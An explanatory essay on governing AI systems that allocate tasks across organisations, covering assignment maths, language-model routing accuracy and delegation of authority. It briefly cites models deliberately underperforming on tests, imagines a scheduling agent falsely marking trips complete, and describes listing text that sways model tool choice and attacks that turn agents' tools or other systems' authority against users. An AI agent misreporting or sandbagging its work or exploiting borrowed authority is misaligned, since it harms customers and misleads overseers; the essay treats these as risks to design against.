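# Governing central AI systems that allocate work across organisations and sectors

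## What a central allocator is and where the evidence comes from

A central allocator is an AI system that decides which organisation, worker or software agent gets which task, across organisations with different owners. Software already does something like this in narrow settings, such as matching drivers to passengers, power stations to demand and donated kidneys to patients. A central allocator would do it for several kinds of work at once. It might assign one company to drive a patient home from hospital and another to visit her the next morning, and neither company would have a say in choosing the other. Governing such a system means settling who writes its rules, who can overrule or stop it, and who pays when a task goes to the wrong place. This is harder than it would be inside one company, because people hurt by a bad decision may have no contract with the body that runs the software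 and no authority over it.

The operator is the body that runs the allocator. It could be a public agency, a private company or a consortium of the system's users. A participating organisation is one that receives tasks from the allocator or submits tasks to it. Many would do both, such as a hospital that requests transport and takes in patients. A sector network is the group of organisations, workers and software agents that do one kind of work, such as health care or transport, under one set of sector rules. The boundary between networks matters because qualifications do not carry over from one to another. A licence to drive a minibus does not entitle anyone to give an injection, so an allocator that spans both networks has to apply two sets of rules to what the customer sees as a single request.

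An orchestrator is an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to plan and act over several steps) that splits a goal into subtasks and assigns them to other agents or to people. A central allocator may well contain an orchestrator. But when an orchestrator directs four agents in one bank's back office, every part of the system has the same owner, so most of the hard questions about allocation between owners don't arise.

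### Between a market and a dispatcher

In an open market, the parties choose each other. A hospital that wants a patient driven home compares prices and picks a firm, and the firm can turn the job down. Inside a single company, a dispatcher assigns the job and the driver does it. Nobody there worries much about which legal entity made the decision, since the same management controls the dispatcher, the van and the driver.

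A central allocator assigns work instead of letting the parties choose, as a dispatcher does, but the parties keep separate owners, budgets, licences and legal duties, as they do in a market. If a patient gets home three hours late, the hospital can fairly object that it didn't choose the transport firm, which didn't choose the job either. The allocator's operator matched them, but it owns no vans and employs no drivers.

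Real systems mix these types, and ride-hailing is the obvious example. *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) described how it worked in the early years of the American companies Uber and Lyft. Drivers were independent contractors who decided when, where and how often to work, as in a market, but they could not choose passengers or set preferences for particular rides. To decline a request from the app, they had to let a 15-second window run out. Drivers with both low passenger ratings and a low acceptance rate risked losing access to the platform. The consequences of refusing work are probably a better test than the wording of the contract. An allocator is close to a recommendation service if participants can decline freely, and close to a boss if declining means they lose future work.

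### An invented regional allocator and its working cycle

The following example is invented and uses round numbers for easy arithmetic. A regional allocator assigns 12,000 tasks a day among care, transport and repair organisations. It runs around the clock, so it averages 500 tasks an hour, or one every 7.2 seconds. Each piece of work sent to a participating organisation counts as one task, even if it began as part of a larger request. Even if only 1% of tasks went to an unsuitable organisation, that would be 120 a day.

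Suppose a hospital wants to discharge an eighty-year-old woman whose front-door lock is broken. At intake, the allocator turns the hospital's request into a structured record of what she needs, where and by when. It then splits the request into three subtasks: a lock repair, a ride and an evening care visit. It puts the repair first because she has to be able to get in. For each subtask, it drops every organisation that fails an eligibility rule, a condition such as holding a licence or having a good safety record. It matches the subtask to one of the remaining organisations using an objective function, the formula that weighs cost, delay, quality and fairness against each other. At dispatch, it sends that organisation the task, along with the information and permissions needed to do it. Afterwards, it checks the reported result against the request, for example whether the door now locks,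 and either closes the task or sends someone else. It also adds the outcome to the data used for later matches, so a repair firm that arrived late tonight may get less work next week.

Most of these steps have a counterpart in published designs for AI orchestrators. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes a planning unit that determines the tasks a goal requires and their order, and a policy unit that attaches the rules. An execution unit runs the tasks, while a control unit handles timing, priorities and recovery. A separate quality component validates outputs before they enter the system's shared record, so that a faulty result does not spread to the tasks that depend on it. The paper's running example is a loan application, which the planning unit divides into data extraction, risk assessment, compliance review and fraud screening.

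The paper is useful as a blueprint, but its efficiency claims deserve little weight. All three authors work for Skan AI, a vendor in this field, and the large savings they report are second-hand, some of them from a company blog.

The loan example also leaves out what is distinctive about a central allocator. Every agent in it works for the lender, who judges the work by its own criteria. In the regional case, the repair firm, the hospital and the operator may disagree about whether the lock was fixed properly, and the outcome affects the repair firm's future income. Splitting also matters more than it seems to, because if the allocator overlooks the lock, no repair firm enters the matching stage, and a fairer objective function would not help the woman on the doorstep.

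Designers can choose how much of the cycle to centralise. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of systems in which several language-model agents work together, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish routing, the choice of which agent handles a subtask, from orchestration, the wider structure in which that choice is made. In a centralised structure, one orchestrator has global authority, while in a distributed one, agents pass work among themselves based on what each can observe locally. Hybrid designs plan centrally and leave execution to local agents. Of the twelve frameworks the survey compares, six are hybrid, three centralised and three distributed. Centralisation makes consistent planning easier, but Qi and colleagues warn that it can limit how far a system can grow and create a single point of failure.

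The regional allocator could also be a hybrid that chooses the care agency and lets the agency choose the carer. It would still be central in the sense that matters here, because the agencies would all get their work from one source and would all lose it at once if that source failed.

### Systems that supply evidence

Five kinds of existing system resemble a central allocator closely enough to learn from, and each falls short of it somewhere.

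The best evidence on how central assignment affects workers comes from ride-hailing. Like a central allocator, a ride-hailing platform assigns work quickly, at large scale, and to people it does not formally employ. But it handles only one simple kind of job, and it also sets the fare. Research on ride-hailing produced one of the field's main terms, "algorithmic management", which Lee and colleagues coined for "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and the institutional arrangements that support them. The term now usually means using software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers.

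Their study was small and qualitative. The researchers interviewed 21 drivers, 19 of whom worked part-time, and 12 passengers. They also read 128 posts from drivers' forums and 132 official company posts and documents. The study shows how assignment software can take over a manager's role, and the researchers noted that a few managers in each city could oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers. It cannot establish how common any particular reaction was, and it describes the apps as they were around 2014.

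Power-grid dispatch is closer to allocation across organisations, since a grid operator decides which generators run and how hard even when rival companies own them. But electricity is interchangeable once it reaches the right place, whereas a care visit from a stranger is a poor substitute for one from a nurse who knows the patient. Researchers are also studying central AI control of grids. Qi and colleagues cite a system called CCMA, in which a single coordinator that learns by trial and error manages the layout of grid connections.

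Air traffic slots are permissions to take off, land or cross busy airspace at a given time. Like a central allocator, the bodies that allocate them divide scarce capacity among competing organisations, and a delay to one assignment can delay others. But airlines have already decided which flight will use each slot they hold, so the slot authority never creates or splits the work.

Organ allocation carries moral weight similar to that of a central allocator's decisions. A matching system ranks patients from many hospitals against medical and ethical criteria, and someone has to be able to defend the ranking. But the system makes far fewer than 500 decisions an hour, and it distributes a scarce good rather than work.

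AI orchestrators can break a loosely worded goal into different kinds of task, the one ability that the other four mostly lack. For example, a health care organisation that the consultancy Deloitte interviewed is building a shared control layer for its agents. One possible use is helping a patient who asks for an urgent appointment and what it will cost. One agent would look for nearby clinics, another would retrieve the insurance details, and an orchestrator would combine the answers. However, typical orchestrators have a single owner and a short operating history.

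The evidence is uneven. The grid, air traffic and organ allocation systems have decades of experience with shared institutions, but those institutions were built around written rules, optimisation software and trained staff. We can learn a good deal from them about how rivals can share one allocator, but little about how a language model behaves in that role. Evidence on the model's behaviour comes from orchestrators, mostly in settings without rival organisations.

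### How widely organisations use orchestrated agents

AI agents are now common in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. The figures include all kinds of agents, even those that work alone.

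Orchestration is rarer. Deloitte surveyed 501 senior people in the United States between April and June 2026 and found that 15% of their organisations (about 75) had reached scaled, orchestrated use of multiple agents. Every organisation in the sample was already at least piloting agents, so the share among all American organisations is almost certainly lower. A quarter of respondents expected agents to coordinate across functions within two years, and 58% within four.

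The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026) found a similar level in its second-quarter survey, with 18% of organisations orchestrating multiple agents across workflows, up from 9% the quarter before. KPMG says it surveyed 204 American business leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. By September, KPMG was reporting that 25% were developing or implementing multi-agent systems, up from 6% in each of the previous two quarters.

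The two KPMG series are hard to reconcile. In the second quarter, 18% of respondents were "orchestrating" several agents but only 6% were working on "multi-agent systems", which most readers would take to mean the same thing. The categories evidently differ, and respondents may not apply them consistently. Both series seem to show real growth, but a jump from 6% to 25% in three months is hard to take at face value.

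Companies outside the United States seem no further along. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*, a Russian trade-press article, reports on a study by the IT services company Tata Consultancy Services of more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries. Nine per cent said their companies used agents that could safely coordinate workflows across different business applications. Ten per cent said their companies let agents make decisions in several business functions at once without a person's approval.

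The median enterprise runs three platforms at once to orchestrate its AI agents, according to survey data reported in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026), an article for the technology news site VentureBeat. Plumb attributes this partly to firms wanting to avoid depending on one supplier and partly to their distrust of suppliers' security and permission controls. If firms hesitate to let one vendor's platform coordinate their own agents, they may be even slower to accept an outside body that coordinates them alongside their competitors.

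None of these figures measures how many central allocators exist. The surveys cover what organisations do with agents in their own operations, so a company that took its tasks from an outside allocator could answer every question without revealing it. Some businesses are moving towards work that crosses company boundaries. In 2025, Accenture announced Trusted Agent Huddle, a product for agent workflows that run between organisations, which Adimulam and colleagues describe as providing governance for secure exchanges between companies. It could become part of a central allocator's infrastructure, but governing exchanges is different from having the power to decide which company gets the work.

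## How tasks are matched to organisations

After the allocator describes a task and excludes organisations that aren't allowed to do it, it scores the rest, assigns tasks within each organisation's capacity, and finds a replacement if the chosen organisation fails. The arithmetic is long established and easy for computers. Most of the difficulty is in the inputs: the task description, the figures organisations report about themselves, and the weights people choose for the scoring.

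### Describing the task and filtering the candidates

An allocator can match a task using only the information in its record. For the woman going home from hospital, the record has to show not just that she needs a ride, but whether she can climb into an ordinary car, when she must leave the ward and what counts as having got her home. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework paper from Google DeepMind, lists the attributes that matter when handing over a task, including how critical it is, how long it should take and whether the result can be checked or undone. It proposes splitting a task until someone can verify the outcome of each piece. This works for fixing a lock, which either turns or doesn't, but less well for a care visit, where much of the quality lies in how the carer behaved.

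Mistakes in the record are hard to repair later. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, planted five kinds of fault in a chain of sums that a Claude model had to work through. When a tool failed, the model did the sum itself and always recovered. When the instruction was ambiguous, it reached the right answer 30% of the time. It never recovered from corrupted context, conflicting outputs from other agents or a step taken too early, and retrying reproduced the fault. Excluding tool failures, one early fault spoiled an average of 0.9 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.7 in a seven-stage one. Some of that growth comes from the test's design, because each sum uses the result of the one before it. The finding about retrying still applies to an allocator, because if the record holds the wrong address, a second repair firm will be sent there too.

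Eligibility rules then remove organisations from the list. An organisation can't make up for failing a rule by doing well elsewhere, as it can with a low score. A rule requiring a wheelchair lift excludes any transport firm without one, however low its price, whereas a slow firm may still win on price. Rules therefore suit requirements that nobody should be able to trade away, such as holding a licence. However, they exclude a firm that narrowly misses a threshold just as completely as one that misses it by a lot.

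### Scoring and assigning: a worked example

In this invented example, three tasks remain, and three organisations, A, B and C, are eligible for all of them. Each organisation can take two tasks.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | €100, 6 hours | €125, 3 hours | €150, 1 hour |
| Task 2 | €110, 5 hours | €100, 4 hours | €150, 1 hour |
| Task 3 | €130, 4 hours | €140, 5 hours | €150, 2 hours |

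Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. Write c(i,j) for the cost of giving task i to organisation j, and let x(i,j) equal 1 if j gets the task and 0 if it doesn't. Write k(j) for the number of tasks that j can take. The allocator then has to

- minimise Σ c(i,j)x(i,j), summed over all tasks and organisations,
- with Σ x(i,j) = 1 for each task, summed over organisations, so that every task goes to exactly one of them,
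- and Σ x(i,j) ≤ k(j) for each organisation, summed over tasks, so that none exceeds its capacity.

If delay has no weight, c(i,j) is just the price. Each task goes to its cheapest organisation, and the capacity limits don't matter. A gets tasks 1 and 3, B gets task 2 and C gets nothing. The total price is €330, and the three customers wait a combined 14 hours.

Now suppose an hour of delay counts as €20. The cost of giving task 1 to A becomes 100 + 6 × 20 = 220, and the full set of scores is:

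| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 220 | 185 | 170 |
| Task 2 | 210 | 180 | 170 |
| Task 3 | 210 | 240 | 190 |

C is now best for all three tasks but has room for only two, so one has to go elsewhere. Moving task 1 to B adds 15 to the total, moving task 2 to B adds 10, and moving task 3 to A adds 20. The allocator moves task 2 because that adds the least. C gets tasks 1 and 3, B gets task 2 and A gets nothing, for a total of 540.

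With a third slot at C, the total would have been 530. The saving of 10 is the slot's shadow price, the amount by which the total would improve if one limit loosened by one unit. Nobody pays this price, but C's manager can use it to see that a third slot is worth opening today if it costs less than €10 on top of the usual €150.

The organisations' prices and speeds were the same in both runs. Only the weight changed, and the work moved from A to C. Other weights give other winners:

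| Value of an hour of delay | A gets | B gets | C gets | Money spent | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below €8.33 | 1 and 3 | 2 | nothing | €330 | 14 hours |
| €8.33 to €10 | 3 | 1 and 2 | nothing | €355 | 11 hours |
| €10 to €12.50 | nothing | 1 and 2 | 3 | €375 | 9 hours |
| €12.50 to €25 | nothing | 2 | 1 and 3 | €400 | 7 hours |
| Above €25 | nothing | 1 | 2 and 3 | €425 | 6 hours |

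When the weight rises from €8 to €11, A goes from two tasks to none. An engineer who set it to €8 as a sensible default would have given A €230 worth of work and C nothing, possibly without realising it.

There are 24 ways to allocate the three tasks without giving all of them to one organisation. Eighteen are wasteful, because some other allocation is at least as good on both money and delay and better on one. Mathematics can't settle the choice among the remaining six, because it depends on how much an hour of somebody's waiting is worth. That is a policy decision, even when it looks like a setting in a configuration file, and whoever controls the weights on money and delay also controls who has work.

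The table shows five of the six possible allocations. The sixth gives task 1 to A, task 2 to B and task 3 to C, at €350 and 12 hours. Only this one gives every organisation a task, but it isn't the best option at any weight on delay, so the allocator would need a fairness term or a rule to choose it. When delay has no weight, capping each organisation at one task would produce this allocation for an extra €20. Eligibility rules can also change the result. If no customer may wait more than three hours for task 1, A can't take that task, B takes it instead, and the total rises from €330 to €355. Rules therefore add costs just as weights do, but people are less likely to notice them.

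### When the chosen organisation fails

Suppose C's vans break down just after the assignment at €20 an hour. B keeps task 2 and takes task 1 at a score of 185, while A takes task 3 at 210. The total rises from 540 to 575, excluding the time it took to notice the breakdown. The allocator also has to withdraw C's permissions and issue new ones.

Tomašev and colleagues list several reasons to reassign a task besides breakdowns: a changed or cancelled request, a more urgent task, a security alert, an overspent budget, a failed check and an organisation that stops answering. They would have the system reassign failed work automatically if someone can undo it, and stop or call a person if nobody can and the task is critical. They also warn that a task can bounce between two barely suitable organisations, and suggest waiting periods or rising fees to prevent this.

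Another suggestion is that an organisation that defaults on an auctioned task might pay the difference if its replacement costs more. In the example, C would owe nothing, because B charges €125 for task 1 and A charges €130 for task 3, both less than C's €150. Yet each customer would wait two hours longer. A penalty based on the full scores would be €35, so a default clause needs to use the same weights as the assignment.

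### Other ways to decide who gets what

The method so far is central assignment, in which one body collects all the figures and solves the whole problem at once. An operator could also run auctions, let requesters choose at prices it sets, or have a language model decide.

| Method | Information it needs | What participants can misreport | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central assignment | Every price, delay and capacity, all up to date | Any of those figures | Gives an exact answer to outdated figures |
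| Auction | Bids for each task | Price, promised speed | Few bidders, or tasks sold in an unlucky order |
| Central price-setting | Demand and free capacity at the posted price | Capacity, urgency | Prices lag behind events |
| Language-model routing | The request and written descriptions of each organisation | Anything in the description | Plausible wrong choices that nobody notices |

Organisations can exploit central assignment with simple lies. Suppose A reports that it can do task 3 in two hours when it really needs four. Its score for that task falls from 210 to 170, and it wins the task. C then has a slot free for task 2, so B loses its only job, although it had nothing to do with task 3. The true total rises by only 10, from 540 to 550, while A gains €130 of work. Losses that small are easy to miss in the overall figures, so the allocator would have to compare each organisation's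 promised and actual times to catch the lie.

Auctions require less information, because no bidder has to reveal its whole cost structure. The best-known design for software agents is the Contract Net Protocol, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980. One agent announces a task, others bid according to what they can do, and the announcer picks the most suitable bid. But bidders have a reason to ask for more than their costs. For example, C could ask nearly €165 for task 1 instead of €150 and still beat B.

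The order of sale also matters. If the allocator auctions tasks 1, 2 and 3 in that order at €20 an hour, C wins the first two and has no capacity left for the third, which goes to A, for a total of 550. Selling task 2 last gives 540, and selling task 1 last gives 545. Auctioning all the tasks as a bundle avoids this problem, but someone must then solve the assignment problem again. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) reports another kind of error in an auction among language-model agents. The auction rarely chose an agent too weak for the job, but it often chose a larger and costlier one than the job required.

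With central price-setting, the operator posts a surcharge on scarce slots and lets each requester choose, rather than assigning tasks itself. If C's surcharge is between €10 and €15, and requesters value an hour at €20, tasks 1 and 3 stay with C and task 2 goes to B, as in the central solution. Below €10 all three requesters want C, and above €15 task 1 leaves as well. The operator can find the right range without seeing anyone's scores, by raising the surcharge whenever C has too many requests. But this takes several rounds, and the regional allocator gets a new task every 7.2 seconds. Price-setting also gives scarce slots to whoever will pay most, so a rich hospital's minor task may get a slot ahead of a poor hospital's urgent one.

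A supplier could hold back slots to drive up the price. C would gain little by doing so here, because it could earn a surcharge of at most €20 by offering one slot, while offering two earns it up to €15 on each. A supplier with no close rivals would have more to gain.

### Routing errors in language-model orchestrators

A language model can route tasks without a table of figures. It reads the request and what each candidate offers, then picks one. It copes better with odd wording than fixed rules do. Chen and colleagues gave routers 26 requests, ten of which had misleading or missing keywords. A keyword-based router got none of those ten right, and a Claude model got them all. However, the researchers designed the ten cases to defeat keyword matching and labelled them themselves. A much simpler program that compared the words in the full description also got all ten right, so the advantage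 came from reading the whole request rather than from using a large model.

The most relevant measurements so far come from *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (Gillespie and Perry, 2026), which tested three models on the catalogue of a working office assistant, with 110 agents offering 584 tools. Routing was nearly perfect at every catalogue size when a request named its tool, but accuracy fell as the catalogue grew when a request only described the need, as in "email the team about Monday's deadline". GPT-5.4's F1 score, which combines how many of the chosen tools were right with how many of the right tools were chosen, fell from 58% with ten agents to 42% with all 110. The model mostly missed suitable tools, though it also picked more wrong ones.

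The length of the list caused part of the trouble. When a separate search step first cut the 584 tools to the 20 closest in meaning, F1 rose to 52.5%. Cutting the list by keyword gave worse results than using the full list. Even when the shortlist always contained the right tools, F1 fell from 79% to 69% as the catalogue grew. With so many similar tools available, the model confused them or picked only some of the suitable ones.

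Real requests were harder. On 1,435 of them, labelled by three linguists, the three models had F1 scores of 28% to 36% with the full list and 44% to 46% with a shortlist. These scores overstate how often an allocator would fail, because an allocator needs only one suitable tool, but a model's F1 score falls if it names one when three exist. With the shortlist, 60% of real requests got at least one correct tool, which is a better guide. If the regional allocator failed on the other 40%, it would send 4,800 tasks a day to the wrong place.

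I would not expect a hospital's requests to do that badly.

Requests to a central allocation system would come as structured forms, whereas many of the test requests were fragments with typing errors. The test catalogue also contained many near-duplicates, such as two email programs. Newer models may do better, although the stronger models in this study performed better at first but then declined in much the same way.

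Two kinds of error in the study would matter a great deal if the work were being divided between rival organisations. When the model chose from the full list, 19% of its choices were general-purpose agents that took requests meant for specialists. A shortlist cut that to 4%, but it left out every suitable tool for 9% of requests. In a regional allocator, the first error would give specialist work to large generalist firms, and the second would mean that no suitable firm was considered for some tasks.

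Routers that choose between AI models instead of organisations also often miss rare specialists. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such routers. On questions that at most three of 20 models could answer, two leading routers found a correct model 25% and 23% of the time, while picking at random would have worked at most 15% of the time. Routers also have trouble learning from such mistakes. As *ORACLE* (2026) points out, most learn from single requests, while the success of a long task becomes clear only at the end.

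Participants can also improve their chances of being chosen through the wording of their listings. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of tool listings that differed in one respect. Adding empty praise, such as "world-class", raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. When the listings were identical, the one in first place led by about 72 points. Praise never led the models to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, but it did lead them to choose tools whose numeric limits were too low for the job. The smaller model made that mistake in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it.

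Showing the limits as separate fields and removing the sales text raised that model's correct choices from 49% to 88%. Wang calls the results provisional, and larger models may be harder to sway, but earlier tests found effects in the same direction. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), some edits to a tool's description led models to use it up to ten times more. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that similarity between the request and the description best predicted which tool a model chose, so a firm could gain work by copying the phrases hospitals use.

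These are reasons to give the language model a smaller role. It can turn a messy request into a structured record, which it does well. Ordinary code can then apply the eligibility rules to verified fields, and a solver can assign the tasks. Neither of these steps needs an organisation's own prose as input.

### Whether a central registry can scale

Central assignment needs a registry that lists who can do what, how well they have done it and whether they are free. Tomašev and colleagues say this is "unlikely to scale" and prefer decentralised market hubs, where delegators advertise tasks and agents or people bid for them. Like Qi and colleagues, they worry about a single point of failure. They add that a central coordinator, like a human manager, can oversee only so much before it becomes a bottleneck. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says a central registry is simple to operate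 but may not scale across organisations. It describes a federated alternative in which each organisation or domain keeps its own list and a shared protocol searches them all. *AgentGate* (2026) routes among whichever agents its local registry can reach, without a complete list.

The DeepMind paper includes no measurement to support its claim. Gillespie and Perry's results don't supply one either. Accuracy fell as their catalogue grew, but the model was reading 584 descriptions at once, and using a shortlist recovered much of the lost accuracy. A database can hold far more entries than that, and eligibility rules remove most of them before a model reads any.

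Market hubs also have a scaling problem. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents ordered meals and hired contractors for customers. When the agents saw 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave fast responders a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better ones. The data were synthetic and the models date from 2025, but a long list of bids seems to worsen a model's choices much as a long registry does.

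Evidence is mixed on whether central coordination reduces errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared designs across 260 configurations and found that agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central coordinator that checked results before combining them. However, *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors spread quickly through hubs and built up more slowly in decentralised networks. The two findings are compatible if the checking is what helps, because a hub that passes on work unchecked can spread a mistake to everyone.

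Size is therefore a weaker objection to central registries than the DeepMind paper suggests. Keeping the entries accurate is harder than handling their number. An organisation's licences rarely change, but its availability changes by the minute, and only the organisation knows it. Market hubs avoid some of this problem because a firm bids when it is free, but someone still has to keep records of the certificates and reputations that make bids credible.

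### Hayek, Lange and the three tasks

Economists debated central allocation long before AI agents existed. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that nobody has all the knowledge a central planner would need. If someone had all the relevant information, a given set of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, he wrote, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic", as the assignment problem is. But this knowledge is scattered among people who know their own circumstances, and the statistics that reach a central board lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions that depend on such details. That person also needs to know how his choice fits into the wider economy, which Hayek thought he could learn from prices.

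Hayek was responding to the Polish economist Oskar Lange, who had argued in the 1930s that a socialist planning board could set prices by trial and error, raising them where there were shortages and lowering them where there were surpluses. Critics had said that no board could solve the many equations involved. In "The Computer and the Market", an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange replied that a computer could now solve them almost at once, and that the market was itself a kind of slow, pre-electronic calculating device.

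Lange was right about computation for a system of this size. The regional allocator handles 500 tasks an hour and 300 organisations, which makes 150,000 possible pairs, a small problem for an ordinary computer. This answers the objection that there would be too many equations to solve, but not Hayek's 1945 argument, which was about where the numbers come from.

Suppose A's six-hour delay for task 1 is an average, and one of its drivers is finishing a job around the corner and could be there in an hour. With delay priced at €20 an hour, A's true score for the task is 120 instead of 220. The best plan is now to give task 1 to A and tasks 2 and 3 to C, for a total of 480. The allocator uses the average, so it keeps its original plan, which totals 540. That plan is optimal for the data the allocator has, but it wastes €60 because the allocator lacks information that the driver has.

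Those who side with Lange on central planning can answer Hayek's objection about local knowledge better now than in 1967. A driver's phone can report her position, so the allocator can update its figures without asking anyone. Much of what Hayek called knowledge of time and place now reaches the allocator automatically, but some of it still doesn't. An organisation may hide a free van because it hopes for a better-paid job later. A carer may know that a client won't open the door to strangers, but the record has no field for that.

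The weight given to delay is even harder to determine, because no sensor can measure it. In a market, each hospital would at least reveal how much it will pay to save an hour, although that amount depends on the hospital's budget as well as the patient's need. With a central allocator, someone has to specify the weight.

The shadow price is a way to use both arguments. The allocator can calculate that a third slot at C is worth €10 today and publish the figure. C's manager can act on it without knowing anything about the three tasks. She only needs to know whether one of her drivers would stay late for less than €10, which the allocator has no good way of finding out.

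## How authority passes from the allocator to those who act

Whoever gets a task also needs some power to carry it out. To take the woman home, the driver needs a van, her address and permission to collect her from the ward. His firm needs the right to charge for the trip, and its scheduling software must be able to instruct him. If the firm is short of vans, it may want to pass the trip to someone else. So when the allocator assigns a task, it also grants rights to spend money, read data, instruct people and delegate further. A delegation chain is the sequence of parties through which a task and its authority pass.

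Delegating work can create what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal hands work to an agent, meaning anyone, human or software, who acts for another. The agent has its own interests and usually knows more than the principal about how the work is going, so it can cut corners or withhold bad news. The transport firm would rather send its cheapest driver than its most careful one.

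Software can go wrong in a similar way, even though it has no wage to protect. If the firm sets its scheduling agent to maximise completed trips, the agent may mark a trip complete when the van reaches the right street. Tomašev and colleagues think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. They expect the problem to change once agents act for different owners who can't see one another's aims, which is normal under a central allocator.

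### The DeepMind framework

The DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes rules for passing authority down such a chain. It reports no experiments, and the rules were written for open markets of agents rather than a central allocator, but most of them would fit either.

How much authority goes with a task depends on how critical it is and whether anyone can check or undo the result. A fall on the steps during a ride home can't be undone, unlike a bad lock repair, which a second locksmith can redo. For routine, reversible work, the framework gives participants standing permissions based on such things as membership or a good record. In high-stakes fields such as health care, permissions last only as long as the task and may first need a person's approval.

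Permissions also narrow at each step, because a participant that passes on part of a task may pass on only the access that part requires. This prevents a compromised subcontractor from gaining all the access held further up the chain. Software can enforce this with a token, a kind of digital pass. The token in *SentinelAgent* (2026) records the giver, the receiver, the permitted actions, the policy limits and an expiry time. It also has a signature and a digital fingerprint of the previous token, so a checker can follow the chain back to the person who started it.

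Reports go back up the chain of delegation. If A hires B and B hires C, A often has no contract with C and cannot see its work. B checks C's work, signs a report on it and sends the report to A with B's own results. A then checks how well B monitors C, perhaps with help from an outside certifier. If B's reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks odd, the system cancels B's permissions and any that B has passed on.

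In a long chain, so many parties share responsibility that nobody may really hold it. To prevent this, the framework uses a liability firebreak, a point fixed in the contracts at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. An agent that accepts liability in effect insures the customer against its subcontractors.

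A firm that earns €60 for a ride can't accept liability for a broken hip unless it has insurance. A scheduling agent has no money of its own, so its acceptance of liability means little unless its owner has agreed to pay. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests placing responsibility on whoever can best prevent, monitor or control a risk, which may not be the party that accepted liability.

Agents that stop for approval also create work for people. If they stopped on 2% of the regional allocator's 12,000 daily tasks, people would have to answer 240 requests a day, or one every six minutes around the clock. The design in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would record who approved each request, but it couldn't ensure that the person thought about the request before approving it.

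### One ride through the chain

In this invented version of the ride home, a health authority runs the hospital and pays for the trip. The authority to act is handed over four times before the driver sets off.

| Handover | Authority that passes | Authority that stays behind | Report that comes back | Event that returns the decision to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health authority to allocator | Choosing an eligible firm, spending up to €80, reading her address and mobility needs | Reading her diagnosis, changing the discharge time | Firm, price, proof that she got home | No eligible firm will do it for €80, so the ward's discharge coordinator decides |
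| Allocator to transport firm | Making this trip for €60, collecting her from the ward, reading her address and mobility needs | Spending the other €20, using a subcontractor without approval | Acceptance, times, any subcontractor's name | The firm wants to subcontract, so the operator's duty manager decides |
| Transport firm to its scheduling agent | Choosing the driver and van, reordering trips, approving up to €15 of overtime | Subcontracting, cancelling trips | Chosen driver, expected times, changes | No driver has legal working hours left, so the firm's dispatcher decides |
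| Scheduling agent to driver | Entering the ward, seeing her name and address, driving her home | Seeing other patients' details, handing her to another driver | Pick-up, arrival, whether she got indoors | She is unwell or can't get in, so the driver calls the ward and the dispatcher |

The spending limit falls from €80 to €60, then to €15 and finally to zero. Her address is passed through every level to the driver, who needs it, but her diagnosis stays with the health authority.

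However, some of the authority comes from the firm rather than the allocator. The allocator can pass on access to the ward, but the right to tell a driver what to do belongs to the firm that employs him. Tokens whose permissions narrow at each step limit only the authority passed down from the allocator, so they wouldn't stop the firm from giving its scheduling agent too much power over staff.

Suppose the van reaches the house at half past five and the lock is still broken. The scheduling agent has another pick-up for the driver at six. If the firm had to report only the arrival, the trip would look complete and the agent would send him on. But the form also requires him to report whether the patient got indoors. That requirement protects her more than any of the spending limits, because he can't close the job and the ward and the dispatcher have to decide what happens next.

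### What narrow permissions can stop

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested one set of permission checks on 99 scripted scenarios, with chains of two to eight handovers and 20 kinds of attack. The checks gave the expected answer every time, though the same researchers designed both the checks and the scenarios. They then tried the checks on an existing set of 1,054 attacks that try to turn an agent's tools against its user. Data theft fell from 100% of attempts to zero, but 60% of the attacks aimed at direct harm still got through. Each of those needed only one action that the agent was permitted to take, much as a driver with permission to enter a ward can still collect the wrong patient.

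An agent may also use another system's authority to get around the limits on its own. The scheduling agent can't see the addresses of patients who travel with other firms, but the allocator can. If the agent asks for those addresses so that it can plan a better route, and the allocator sends them, the limit on the agent's token has failed to protect them. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, says that language-model agents are particularly prone to it because they tend to trust what other agents send them. It recommends checking a requester's authority at every sensitive action, as well as at the start of a task.

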